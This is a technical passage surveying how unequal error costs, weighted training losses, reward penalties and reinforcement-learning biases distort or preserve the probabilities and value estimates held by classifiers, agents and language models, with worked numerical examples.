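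This works only if the system can observe the costs. If they vary from case to case and the system cannot observe them, it does best to use their averages, which gives it a single threshold again. Varied costs ensure that the system keeps the information behind its choices, but it could still store every probability with its odds multiplied by ten and adjust each threshold to match. The more thresholds it had to adjust, the less it would gain from storing probabilities this way.

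### Agents that can pursue many goals

A range of goals, like a range of cost ratios, can require an agent to learn accurate probabilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The model consists of transition probabilities, each the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

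Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they do not change over time. The agent sees the state fully, is told its goal, and always takes the same action given the same goal and history. Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, for example "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The agent need not be perfect. Its chance of achieving each goal has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can query the agent can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

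√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.2, the failure rate is 10% and the agent can handle goals with 100 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.06. With 1,000 sub-goals it is at most 0.02.

The proof gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with probability 0.2. The agent must press the lever ten times, and bet beforehand on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. For r = 1, "more than" is the better bet, because the probability that the door opens at most once is only 0.38. For r = 2, "at most" is better, with a probability of 0.68. A good agent therefore switches bets between r = 1 and r = 2, and an observer can infer from this that the door opens about twice in ten tries. An agent that believed the probability to be 0.71 would switch only at r = 7. At r = 4 it would bet on more than four openings and succeed 3% of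 the time, while the other bet would succeed 97% of the time. A distorted belief that does no harm in one kind of decision can therefore make the agent perform very badly in another.

The bets involve no unequal costs. Making failure at a goal ten times as costly would not change the best way to pursue it, which would still be whatever gives the highest chance of success. The theorem therefore does not show what happens in general to an agent trained under unequal costs. It does imply that if such an agent becomes competent at a broad range of long tasks, its behaviour cannot rest on badly distorted probabilities for the transitions in those tasks.

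Two exceptions, rare events and short-sighted agents, matter for error management. If P is 0.01, with 100 sub-goals and a 10% failure rate, the theorem permits an error of about 0.015, which is larger than P. The agent could overestimate a rare danger by a factor of two and still satisfy the theorem, and error management predicts the largest biases for rare dangers. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices place no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. A classifier that makes one decision per patient under one fixed cost ratio is in much the same position.

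Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on varying amounts of experience from it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. But they were accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

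*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later loosened these conditions by requiring good performance only on average and allowing agents that choose partly at random. The argument starts from how much a wrong bet lowers an agent's success rate. If an agent falls 5% short of the best possible success rate on bets whose two options have 90% and 10% chances of winning, it chooses wrongly 5.6% of the time. When the chances are 60% and 40%, the same shortfall allows wrong choices 15% of the time. Competence therefore constrains an agent's probabilities tightly when the two chances are far apart but only loosely when they are close. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent draws distinctions its tasks never test.

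*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers randomised agents, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit matters because an agent that flipped a coin on every bet would achieve at least half the best success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The result extends to agents that cannot see the full state, but only for goals defined in terms of the true state. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may be able to succeed without knowing the underlying probabilities. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents are specialists in particular sets of goals. It guarantees accuracy only for specific transitions, but does not require very long goals.

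In all these proofs, the researcher infers the agent's model of the world from its choices. Richens and colleagues note that this shows the information is present in the policy, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. The method also depends on telling the agent its goal and then changing that goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that are not told their goal and have to infer their situation from experience, so any model of the world must be in their memory. Many deployed systems similarly have to infer the stakes from context.

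### Losses that weight one error more heavily

The clearest case of distortion comes from a standard technique. Engineers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss, which charges −ln r when the event happens and −ln(1 − r) when it does not, where r is the predicted probability. This is a proper scoring rule. To make the classifier more sensitive to a dangerous condition, they often multiply the charge on positive cases by a weight w. The expected loss is then

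−w × p × ln r − (1 − p) × ln(1 − r)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives w × p / r = (1 − p) / (1 − r), which rearranges to

r / (1 − r) = w × p / (1 − p)

The best prediction therefore has w times the true odds. With w = 10, the best prediction for an event with a true probability of 0.2 is 0.71. Agent B in the earlier two-agent example could have acquired its beliefs this way.

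Changing the training data has the same effect. A weight of 10 is equivalent to including every positive case ten times, or to discarding nine out of ten negative ones. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of negative examples by p* / (1 − p*) makes a classifier that decides at 0.5 behave as though its threshold were p*. For a cost ratio of 10, p* is 1/11 and the multiplier is 1/10. The classifier is then calibrated for a population in which the disease is far more common than it really is, so its outputs are wrong only when someone applies them to ordinary patients.

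Because the distortion follows a formula, anyone who knows the weight w can reverse the distortion by dividing the odds by w. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) describes class weighting as incompatible with calibration and proposes a correction of this kind, which it tests on 112,120 chest X-rays. But users of a finished system often do not know the weight, and the formula assumes that training reached its best solution.

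Weighting may also do damage that no formula can repair. With a weight of 99, true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.96 and 0.99. Once the classifier gives nearly every patient a high probability, distinguishing between patients with these two risks barely lowers its loss, so training pushes it less to learn the difference. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens. The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays and everyday images, either with or without the weights in the loss. They then applied the odds formula to the unweighted networks' predictions and compared both kinds of network by the weighted loss, which the weighted networks had been trained to minimise.

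The unweighted networks did better on average in all seven comparisons. When the weights favoured pneumonia by 99 to 1, the average loss was 0.749 for the unweighted networks and 0.805 for the weighted ones, a difference of 7%. For cats in an image benchmark, the difference was 27%. Gains in measured decision quality were smaller, with improvements in five comparisons and no difference in two. Autor and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker incentives to learn. But the comparison did not correct the weighted networks' outputs, so some of the gap could instead come from weighted networks that learned just as much but missed their ideal probabilities.

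Either way, the practical advice agrees with Elkan's from 24 years earlier, which was to learn from the data as they are and bring in the costs when making decisions. Elkan had a different reason. He argued that rebalancing had little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, so it often failed to make them sensitive to costs.

### A threshold that cannot move

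Weighted cross-entropy changes how a system is rewarded for the probability it reports. Unequal rewards for actions can also distort the system's beliefs if its threshold for acting is fixed at an estimated probability of 0.5. If a miss is penalized R times as heavily as a false alarm, acting is the better choice once the true probability passes 1 / (1 + R). The system therefore chooses correctly only if its estimate passes 0.5 at that point.

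The costs determine only that crossing point. For a cost ratio of 10, the system can put it in the right place by multiplying the odds by ten, by adding 0.41 to every probability, or by estimating 0.1 for every case below the crossing and 0.9 for every case above it. We can therefore predict the direction of the distortion and where it crosses the threshold from unequal costs, but its size elsewhere depends on the system's design and on whatever else the training rewards.

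Adding a proper score makes the prediction more specific. Suppose that the system receives the Brier penalty on its report, plus a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, and must act whenever its report is 0.5 or more. At a true probability of 0.2, an honest report means holding back, with an expected penalty of 2. Reporting 0.5 means acting, with a much lower expected penalty of 0.8 plus an extra Brier penalty of 0.09. The best report is exactly 0.5 for every true probability between about 0.105 and 0.5, and the truth everywhere else. The reports would therefore pile up at the threshold rather than show a steady inflation of the odds. Honesty at 0.2 is better only if the Brier penalty is given more than about 13 times as much weight.

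A training penalty can also keep a model's threshold from fully adjusting to the costs of errors. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for departing from its earlier behaviour. Yamin and colleagues, in their comparison of reported probabilities with decisions, note that their general model of a nearly rational agent includes this case. Suppose that a model used to act 10% of the time regardless of the evidence, that a miss now costs 10 and a false alarm 1, and that the penalty has the usual form with a weight of 1. The model becomes as likely to act as to hold back when 11p − 1 equals ln 9, at a probability of about 0.29. Its implied cost ratio is 2.4 instead of 10, although its beliefs may be perfectly accurate. Distorting those beliefs would not help, because the penalty depends only on the model's behaviour. Excessive caution or boldness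 may therefore reflect only the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour.

### Imprecise reports

Under a proper scoring rule, the truth is the best report, but the rule may penalize an error in one direction more than an equal error in the other. This asymmetry affects only a system that cannot report exactly what it intends.

Under unweighted cross-entropy loss, when the true probability is 0.8, reporting 0.95 adds 0.140 to the expected loss, while reporting 0.65 adds only 0.054. If a system's reports come out 0.15 above its target half of the time and 0.15 below it the other half, aiming at 0.8 gives an average extra loss of 0.097. The best target is about 0.74, which cuts the extra loss to 0.067. A system that aims there will be underconfident on average, even though the scoring rule is proper. If the noise shrinks to 0.05 in each direction, the best target rises to 0.79. The Brier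 score penalises errors in both directions equally, so its best target remains 0.8 however large the noise is.

The best target shifts towards 0.5 rather than towards "yes" or "no". When the true probability is 0.2, the best target under the larger noise is 0.26. Weighted losses, in contrast, raise both probabilities.

Restricting the probabilities a system can report has a similar effect. Suppose it can report only 50% or 90%, and the true probability is 72%. The extra Brier penalty is 0.048 for reporting 50% and 0.032 for reporting 90%, so it should report 90%. Under cross-entropy the extra losses are 0.100 and 0.128, so it should report 50%. The system would therefore be overconfident under the Brier score and underconfident under cross-entropy, although both are proper scoring rules. For well-designed rewards, Tan and colleagues prove that the best report is always one of the two nearest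 permitted values on either side of the true probability, which limits the error to the gap between them. They also designed proper rewards that deliberately penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unevenly, and suggest that these could be useful when a model's capacity is limited or its training is difficult.

Limited capacity does not always cause bias. Suppose a system cannot distinguish cases with a probability of 0.1 from equally common cases with a probability of 0.5. Under any proper scoring rule, its best report for both is 0.3. That report loses information but is calibrated, because 30% of those events will happen. Under such a rule, uneven penalties bias the reports only if something, such as noise or a short list of permitted answers, stops the system from reporting its best estimate. This bias should fade as the system becomes more precise, whereas the bias from a weighted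 loss remains however capable the system is.

### Forecasts of a quantity

Many systems predict an amount instead of a probability, and economists worked out long ago how unequal costs affect such forecasts. Suppose a hospital expects to need 100 doses of a drug next week, with a standard deviation of 10 and a normal distribution. Each dose it is short costs 3 and each dose left over costs 1. Raising the forecast slightly costs 1 per unit if demand turns out to be lower and saves 3 per unit if demand turns out to be higher. The two balance when

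P(demand below forecast) × 1 = P(demand above forecast) × 3

This happens when demand has a 0.75 probability of falling below the forecast. In a normal distribution, that point lies 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so the best forecast is 106.7 doses.

*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) showed that the best forecast under unequal costs is generally biased and that the best amount of bias changes over time. In the hospital's case, the best amount of bias depends on how uncertain demand is. If the standard deviation doubles to 20, the best forecast rises to 113.5. Under another common loss, which rises exponentially on one side and roughly linearly on the other, the best bias is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the same doubling would quadruple it.

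Whether 106.7 is a false belief depends on what the number is supposed to mean. It is 6.7 doses too high as an estimate of average demand, but it is correct as the 75% quantile, the level that demand stays below three times out of four. The forecaster may know the whole distribution perfectly and have picked the point that suits the costs. In that case, the forecast is equivalent to a decision, and its bias is equivalent to a threshold shift.

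A single forecast, like a single choice, cannot show whether a forecaster holds a mistaken belief or is allowing for unequal costs. A forecaster who mistakenly believed that average demand was 106.7, and whose errors cost the same in both directions, would give the same number as a well-informed forecaster for whom shortages cost three times as much as leftovers. Asking both for forecasts under different costs can distinguish them. The well-informed forecaster should answer 100 if the costs are equal and 93.3 if they are reversed. The mistaken one will answer 106.7 under equal costs and, if told that shortages cost three times as much as leftovers, will add the same safety margin to that and answer 113.5.

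Granger (1999) concluded in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* that forecasts of the average are best only in a very limited class of situations, so forecasters should generally supply the whole distribution and let users apply their own costs. Elkan gave the same advice for classifiers. A network trained to output one number under an unequal loss cannot follow this advice. Its training does not reward it for representing the average, and anyone who reads its output as an average will mistake a sensible safety margin for an error.

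### Predictions for each training condition

In the table, R is the cost ratio.

| Training condition | Prediction for the belief | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for actions only, one cost ratio, free threshold | No need for distortion, but little pressure for accuracy away from the threshold | Choices are right under the training costs, and stated probabilities may be off in scale |
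| Proper scoring rule for the report, with actions rewarded separately | Accurate | Reports match frequencies, whatever the costs of acting |
| Many cost ratios, all visible to the system | Accurate enough to choose correctly at every threshold tested | Choices change at the right probability when the costs change |
| Many long goals, achieved at a high rate | Accurate for the transitions that the goals involve; rare events may be far off | Bets on how often an outcome occurs switch at the right number |
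| Cross-entropy with weight w on positive cases | Odds multiplied by w | Dividing the odds by w restores calibration |
| Rewards for actions only, threshold stuck at 0.5 | Distorted so that the estimate passes 0.5 at a true probability of 1 / (1 + R) | The size of the distortion grows with R near the crossing and may vary elsewhere |
| Noisy or coarse reports with uneven penalties | Reports lean towards the less heavily penalised error | The lean shrinks as reports become more precise |
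| Point forecast, with underestimates a times as costly as overestimates | The forecast is the a / (a + 1) quantile; the belief behind it can be accurate | The bias grows with uncertainty and reverses when the costs do |

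## Simulated reinforcement learners and their value estimates

Many reinforcement learners learn a value for each action and contain no probabilities. The value is an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking the action. It is the nearest thing to a belief in a simple learner, and experience can prove it wrong. If the estimate is 10 and the total reward averages 6, the estimate is too optimistic.

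Unequal error costs do not by themselves make value estimates wrong, because the costs are part of what the learner estimates. Suppose that 20% of a group of patients are ill, a missed illness costs 10 and needless treatment costs 1. Not treating then has a value of −2 and treating has a value of −0.8. A learner with these estimates treats everyone in the group, and both estimates are correct. But the learner cannot recover the probability of illness or the cost of a miss from the value alone, since −2 could also represent a 40% chance of losing 5. If the cost of a miss changes, the learner has to learn its values again.

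Value estimates still go wrong in several well-known ways, and designers sometimes bias them on purpose. Unequal penalties for errors are the direct cause less often than one might expect.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, the learner updates the value of an action after each step by moving it towards a target:

reward received + γ × highest estimated value in the next state

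Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Taking the highest estimate biases the target upward. Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the learner's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 on average, because it is the one with the largest error. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), Thrun and Schwartz showed in 1993 that if the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, each target can be too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. That is about a third of ε for two actions and about four fifths for ten.

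The error also builds up because each inflated value enters the target for the state before it. If every state had ten actions that earned no reward and the random errors never shrank, a learner with γ = 0.9 would come to expect a reward of almost 14 instead of zero.

This inflation occurs even when all errors are equally serious. If it adds the same amount to every value, it doesn't affect behaviour, because the ranking of the actions stays the same. It does harm when it is uneven. For example, a state with ten poorly known, worthless actions appears to be worth 1.54, so the learner will prefer it to a state that reliably gives a reward of 1.

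Van Hasselt's correction, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to supply its value, so an overestimate in the first set no longer inflates the target. With ten actions all worth 0, the bias disappears. If the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate instead. For example, when two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the errors again have standard deviation 1, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. Under double Q-learning, the first set picks the better action only 76% of the time, so the second set's value for the chosen action averages 0.76. Van Hasselt proved in 2010 that the method slightly underestimates the best value under suitable assumptions, and *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) starts from that result.

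The estimate of 0.76 is too low for a learner that always picks the better action, but it is calibrated as a forecast of the learner's own results. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation by comparison with what the learner's current policy would earn, and a learner that picks the better action 76% of the time earns exactly 0.76. The common version of the correction for large neural networks, Double DQN, uses the main network to choose an action and an older copy of the same network to evaluate it, so their errors are not independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* says that this only partly reduces the bias.

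### Options given up too early

A learner that overestimates an action will try it, receive less reward than it estimated and correct the estimate, but one that underestimates an action may never try it again and so never correct the error. Denrell and March called the resulting pessimism the hot stove effect in 2001.

Suppose an option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a learner tries it a second time only if the first result was positive. Half of all learners get a negative first result, averaging −0.80, and stop there. The other half get a positive first result, averaging 0.80, and try again. Their second result averages 0, which pulls their average down to 0.40. The average belief across all learners is therefore −0.20, even though each learner's belief is the average of the results it saw.

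A learner that samples less after bad results, without stopping completely, can still underestimate the true value. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. Such learners' final estimates are too low by 0.14 on average, and 59% end up below the true value. If payoffs vary five times as much, the bias is five times as large. The bias reverses if the learner samples more after bad results than after good ones, and it fades as samples accumulate.

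Costs could affect beliefs here by changing how good a first result has to be before the learner tries again. But a stricter standard does not necessarily make the learner more pessimistic. In the two-trial example, if the first result has to exceed 1 rather than 0, the average belief is −0.12 instead of −0.20, because most learners then stop after a single result, which is unbiased. The bias comes from mixing learners that stopped with learners that went on, and it is largest when the standard equals the option's true average.

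*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) models a choice in which one error is worse than the other. A walker must repeatedly choose between crossing a field that may hide a snake and taking a safe detour. The walker starts with a prior belief about the danger, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises total expected payoff, giving less weight to later payoffs. The best strategy is to cross until a bite makes the detour the better choice, then take the detour forever. The walker never switches after a safe crossing, and learns nothing more after switching because only crossing reveals whether a snake was there.

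De Lara proves that if the danger is low enough to make crossing worthwhile, a walker that gives up crossing must be overestimating it. Suppose the walker loses 1 point for taking the detour, 10 for a bite and none for a safe crossing. Crossing is then worthwhile if the chance of a snake is below 10%. Because crossing also provides information, a walker with a good strategy never gives it up while its estimate is below 10%. So if the true chance is 5%, every walker that has given up believes it is at least 10%.

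Here the penalties help create a false belief, although not in the way error management theory predicts. If the penalty for a bite is 15 instead of 10, more walkers give up, because they do so at lower estimates. But the estimate at which giving up can make sense falls to about 7%, which is closer to the truth. A higher penalty therefore leads more walkers to make the error without necessarily making the error larger.

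It is also unclear whether this should be called an error. Suppose half of all fields have a 5% chance of a snake and half have a 50% chance, and a walker gives up after a bite on its first crossing. The correct Bayesian estimate is then 46%, which is about nine times too high in a safe field. But ten out of eleven such bites happen in dangerous fields, and the average danger across all the fields where they happen is 46%, so the walker is calibrated. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners with the right prior are correct on average, however their beliefs affect their sampling. Most of them can still end up with estimates that are too low. In one of his simulations 58% did, although they held their low estimates with less confidence than the others held their high ones. Early stopping therefore distorts the beliefs of learners that take plain averages. A Bayesian can be wrong in many individual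 places without any belief distortion in McKay and Efferson's sense.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

Many models of human and animal learning include two learning rates. After each result the learner moves its value V towards the reward it received, covering a fraction a₊ of the distance if the result was better than expected and a₋ if it was worse. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. The value stops drifting when the average upward movement, p × a₊ × (1 − V), equals the average downward movement, (1 − p) × a₋ × V. That happens at

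V = a₊p / (a₊p + a₋(1 − p))

With p = 0.5, a₊ = 0.3 and a₋ = 0.1, the value settles at 0.75. The learner's odds are the true odds multiplied by a₊/a₋, and more experience does not remove this distortion. A weighted cross-entropy loss distorts the odds in the same way. A ratio of ten would turn a true probability of 0.2 into Agent B's 0.71.

Simulations show that this distortion can earn more reward, even though both errors carry the same penalty. *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes* (Cazé and van der Meer, 2010) compared learners on pairs of options. The learner that gave more weight to good surprises did best when the options gave rewards with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, while the one that gave more weight to bad surprises did best at 0.8 and 0.9.

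This is because, under the formula, learning three times as fast from good surprises turns 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.25 and 0.43, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.18. Simulated learners usually choose with some randomness, and they pick the better option more reliably when the gap is wide. Under the usual choice rule with a moderate amount of noise (a "temperature" of 0.1), the wider gap raises the share of correct choices from 73% to 86%. At 0.8 and 0.9, the same optimism would narrow the gap to 0.04 because no value can exceed 1, while pessimism would widen it.

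False values help only because the noise in the choices is fixed. A learner that could reduce its temperature from 0.1 to 0.056 would choose just as well with accurate values. *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) tested learners at different noise levels, showing them the results of both options on every trial. The biased learners learned faster from results that favoured their choice, which were wins for the option they had taken and losses for the other. Without noise, a learner that kept accurate running averages did best, though only by about 0.2%. At temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the biased learner did better by 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5%.

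In one example, the better option gave a reward 65% of the time, but the biased learner valued it at about 0.8 and undervalued the poorer option. A stronger bias was harmful. Learners that updated nine times as fast on confirming evidence as on disconfirming evidence sometimes settled on the poorer option and stayed with it because they gave too little weight to evidence against it. Lefebvre and colleagues also simulated an experiment that Palminteri and colleagues had run on people in 2017, using the noise level that the earlier researchers had estimated for each participant. Most participants' estimated learning rates were close to the combinations that earned the most reward in the simulation. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review, reports the same bias in learning across different tasks and species.

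Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, used simulated selection to set agents' learning rates. Each of 1,000 agents spent 160 trials choosing between pairs of options and saw only the result of the option it chose. In each of 200 generations, the worst 5% of agents left no descendants and the best 5% left two each. In six of the seven environments with stable payoffs, every run ended with agents that learned faster from good surprises than from bad ones. In the seventh and richest environment, where the options gave a reward 45% and 95% of the time, 64% of runs ended with agents that learned faster from bad surprises.

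Wider gaps can't fully explain these results. With payoffs of 25% and 75%, a threefold bias narrows the final gap from 0.5 to 0.4, yet optimism evolved there too. The agents often had only 20 trials with each pair, so their values may not have settled. Optimism probably helped partly because an agent that gives little weight to bad luck will stay with a good option after one poor result. Fitness depended only on how often an agent chose the better option, so a consistent bias evolved without any difference in the cost of errors. Finding such a bias in a trained agent is therefore poor evidence that unequal costs produced it.

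### Pessimism by design

Some designers want value estimates that are too low. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records, such as past treatments in a hospital, cannot test its estimates by trying treatments itself. If it overestimates a treatment that appears rarely in the records, it will choose that treatment and not discover the mistake during training, whereas underestimating it only makes the agent stay with a better-known one. Conservative Q-learning therefore lowers the values of actions that have little support in the records.

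Another way to lower values is to keep several estimates of each action's value and use the smallest, as in *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020). The number of estimates then controls the bias. In the earlier example of ten worthless actions, if the estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the highest value averages 1.54 with one estimate per action, 0.67 with two, almost exactly 0 with four, and −0.55 with eight. A designer who worries more about overestimates can add more estimates.

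These methods bias values downward because overestimates do more harm than underestimates, but the designer builds in that bias. The agent does not learn that overestimates are worse. The designer could instead keep the estimates accurate and have the agent allow for uncertainty when it chooses. Suppose one treatment has an estimated benefit of 1.0 with a standard error of 1.0, and another has 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1. An agent that stores all four numbers can subtract one standard error from each estimate when it chooses, comparing 0 with 0.7. It will make the same choice as an agent that stores only the reduced values, but it can still report that the first treatment probably works better.

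Risk-sensitive methods estimate something other than the average outcome, usually by giving extra weight to poor outcomes. A learner does this automatically if it learns faster from bad surprises than from good ones. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.5 on average, but a learner with learning rates of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.3 for bad ones values it at 0.25, so it prefers a guaranteed 0.4. People seem to behave similarly. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes 2012 work by Niv and colleagues in which participants who learned more from bad surprises than from good ones also avoided risk.

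0.25 is wrong as an estimate of the average, but it is the exact value of an expectile, a statistic that balances shortfalls against surpluses after weighting them unequally. Like the hospital's forecast of 106.7 doses, it need not reflect a false belief.

### Shaped rewards and heavy penalties for failure

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a shaping reward is safe, in the sense that it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, if it comes from a potential, a number Φ that the designer assigns to each state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

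γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station, and the potential Φ(s) of each state s is minus the number of steps remaining. Ignoring the discount, shaping adds 1 to the reward for each step closer and subtracts 1 for each step away. These changes cancel if the robot walks in a circle. Over any complete route, their sum depends only on where the robot started, so they cannot make one route better than another. In the shaped problem, the correct value of each action in state s is its original value minus Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

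Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any addition without this form makes the wrong policy optimal in some environment. They cite a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in small circles because its designers rewarded it for progress towards a goal without penalising it for moving away.

A large penalty for failure does not have the safe form either. If a designer gave the state "crashed" a potential of −100, the robot would lose about 100 on entering it and then gradually regain the whole amount, a little at each step it stayed there. A penalty that the robot never regains changes which policy is best, and designers usually intend this change.

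Suppose a delivery robot has a shortcut that saves 5 units per trip but leads to a crash 2% of the time. If a crash does 50 units of damage, the shortcut is worth 4 on average and the robot should use it. If the designer sets the penalty at 500 to be safe, the shortcut is worth −5 and the robot should avoid it. The larger penalty lowers the crash risk above which the robot should avoid the shortcut from 10% to 1%. The value of −5 accurately forecasts the rewards used in training, so the robot has no false belief about them, but someone who read it as a forecast of real damage would be badly misled.

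But the robot has to learn these values from experience, and a heavy penalty can interact with the hot stove effect as it learns. Suppose it tries the shortcut up to 50 times but stops as soon as its average payoff drops below zero.

| Penalty for a crash | Robots that give up the shortcut | Average crash rate in the robots' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 6.9% |
| 500 | 64% | 7.6% |
| Any, if the robot must complete all 50 trips | none | 2.0% |

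Raising the penalty tenfold more than triples the share of robots that give up. It barely changes the average crash rate they have experienced, which was already more than three times the true rate because of early stopping. Under the heavier penalty, individual robots' experienced crash rates range from 0% for the 36% that never crashed to 100% for those that crashed on their first trip. A robot that has given up will keep its estimate even if the designer later reduces the penalty, because it no longer takes the trips that would correct that estimate.

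Heavy penalties also make payoffs noisier. The standard deviation of the payoff from one trip is about 7 with the smaller penalty and 70 with the larger one. Both the inflation from taking maximums and the pessimism from early stopping tend to grow with this noise. A heavy penalty can therefore enlarge errors in either direction, so a designer who sees large errors in an agent's value estimates cannot assume that they make the agent more cautious.

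### Perception under one goal and under many

All these learners have correct information about which state they are in. Selection or training could also shape that information. According to Hoffman and colleagues' interface theory of perception, evolution favours senses that show how useful things are rather than what they are like. For example, a hypothetical frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water would gain nothing from distinguishing water that is too salty from water that is too fresh, so its senses might show both as the same "bad" colour.

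In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) asked what happens if the frog also has to find food in fresh water. Their simulated agents saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green. A payoff function, which changed with the goal, set each quantity's value. Agents knew the current payoff function and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff, but the colour they saw for each quantity could not change with the goal. The researchers counted perception as veridical if it followed the order of the quantities, for example by showing 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green.

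Each condition had 1,000 runs of 1,500 generations. With a single payoff function, veridical perception dominated in only 8% of runs, generally those where the payoffs happened to be higher at one end. It dominated in 12% of runs with five functions, a majority with 200 and 97% with 2,000. Accuracy evolved even though selection rewarded only payoffs, much as the theorem on general agents would suggest. But it took a large number of goals, and a two-colour sense that respects order is still a very crude picture of the world. The result also depends on the agents knowing which goal applies and on their perception being unable to adapt to that goal.

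*Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva) proves a general version. If a single fixed encoding of the world has to serve many tasks, selection favours keeping two states separate whenever some task treats them differently, as far as the encoding's capacity allows. States that no task distinguishes can be merged without loss. When there is too little capacity to keep all the others separate, the loss from merging two equally common states grows with the squared difference in their value, averaged across tasks. This average is 1 for two states that differ by 10 on only one task in a hundred, and 0.25 for two that differ by 0.5 on every task, so it is more important to preserve the distinction that matters for the rare, high-stakes task.

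Unequal stakes thus affect which details an agent can perceive. An agent with limited capacity may perceive dangerous situations in more detail than harmless ones, but limited capacity alone need not make it overestimate danger.

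## Language models rewarded for stating confidence

A language model can state its confidence in an answer as a number, and a developer can reward that number as well as the answer. Researchers can then penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and see whether the model's stated confidence shifts towards the less penalised error. Tan and colleagues tested this by training the same small models on the same questions under 13 different rewards. They varied the penalties for misstating confidence, not for missing an event or raising a false alarm, so the experiment tests error management only by analogy. But few other studies hold the model and the data fixed while changing the penalties.

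In their setting, the model gives an answer and a confidence c. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

E(c, p) = p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

The usual correctness-only reward sets f to 1 and g to 0. Other choices of f and g make the model lose something when c differs from p. Tan and colleagues call this loss the miscalibration penalty:

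E(p, p) − E(c, p)

It is an overconfidence penalty if c is above p and an underconfidence penalty if c is below p.

### Eight rewards for the same honest report

Eight of the 13 rewards form what Tan and colleagues call a spectrum. Under seven of them the honest report is the only best one, and under the correctness-only reward it is as good as any other. They differ in how much the model loses by erring in each direction. The mathematics behind this is short. If honest reporting is to be optimal, f and g have to change with c in step, according to a single weight v(c) that is never negative:

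f′(c) = (1 − c) × v(c) and g′(c) = −c × v(c)

The miscalibration penalty is then the integral of |x − p| × v(x) over confidences x between p and c. A constant weight of 2 gives a penalty of (c − p)², which is the same in both directions. The resulting scoring rule is the Brier score with an extra point for a correct answer, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-1. If v rises with confidence, overshooting by 0.2 carries a larger penalty than undershooting by 0.2. If v falls, overshooting carries the smaller penalty.

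Their "Overconfidence-k" rewards use a weight proportional to 1 / (1 + kx), which falls as confidence x rises, so they are lenient towards overconfidence. Their "Underconfidence-k" rewards use 1 / (1 + k(1 − x)), which rises with confidence, so they are lenient towards underconfidence. A larger k strengthens either effect. The Brier-log hybrid is the most extreme, with a weight of 1 / (1 − x) that grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

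The models were Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. In HotpotQA, the model answers a question using ten supplied passages, only two of which are relevant. HotpotQA-Modified removes two passages at random, so a third of the questions lose one relevant passage and another third lose both. Qwen 2.5 was trained on all four datasets, Qwen 3 on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, and Gemma on HotpotQA-Modified only, which makes seven combinations of model and dataset. Each model received the same instructions under every reward, so the instructions cannot explain differences between rewards.

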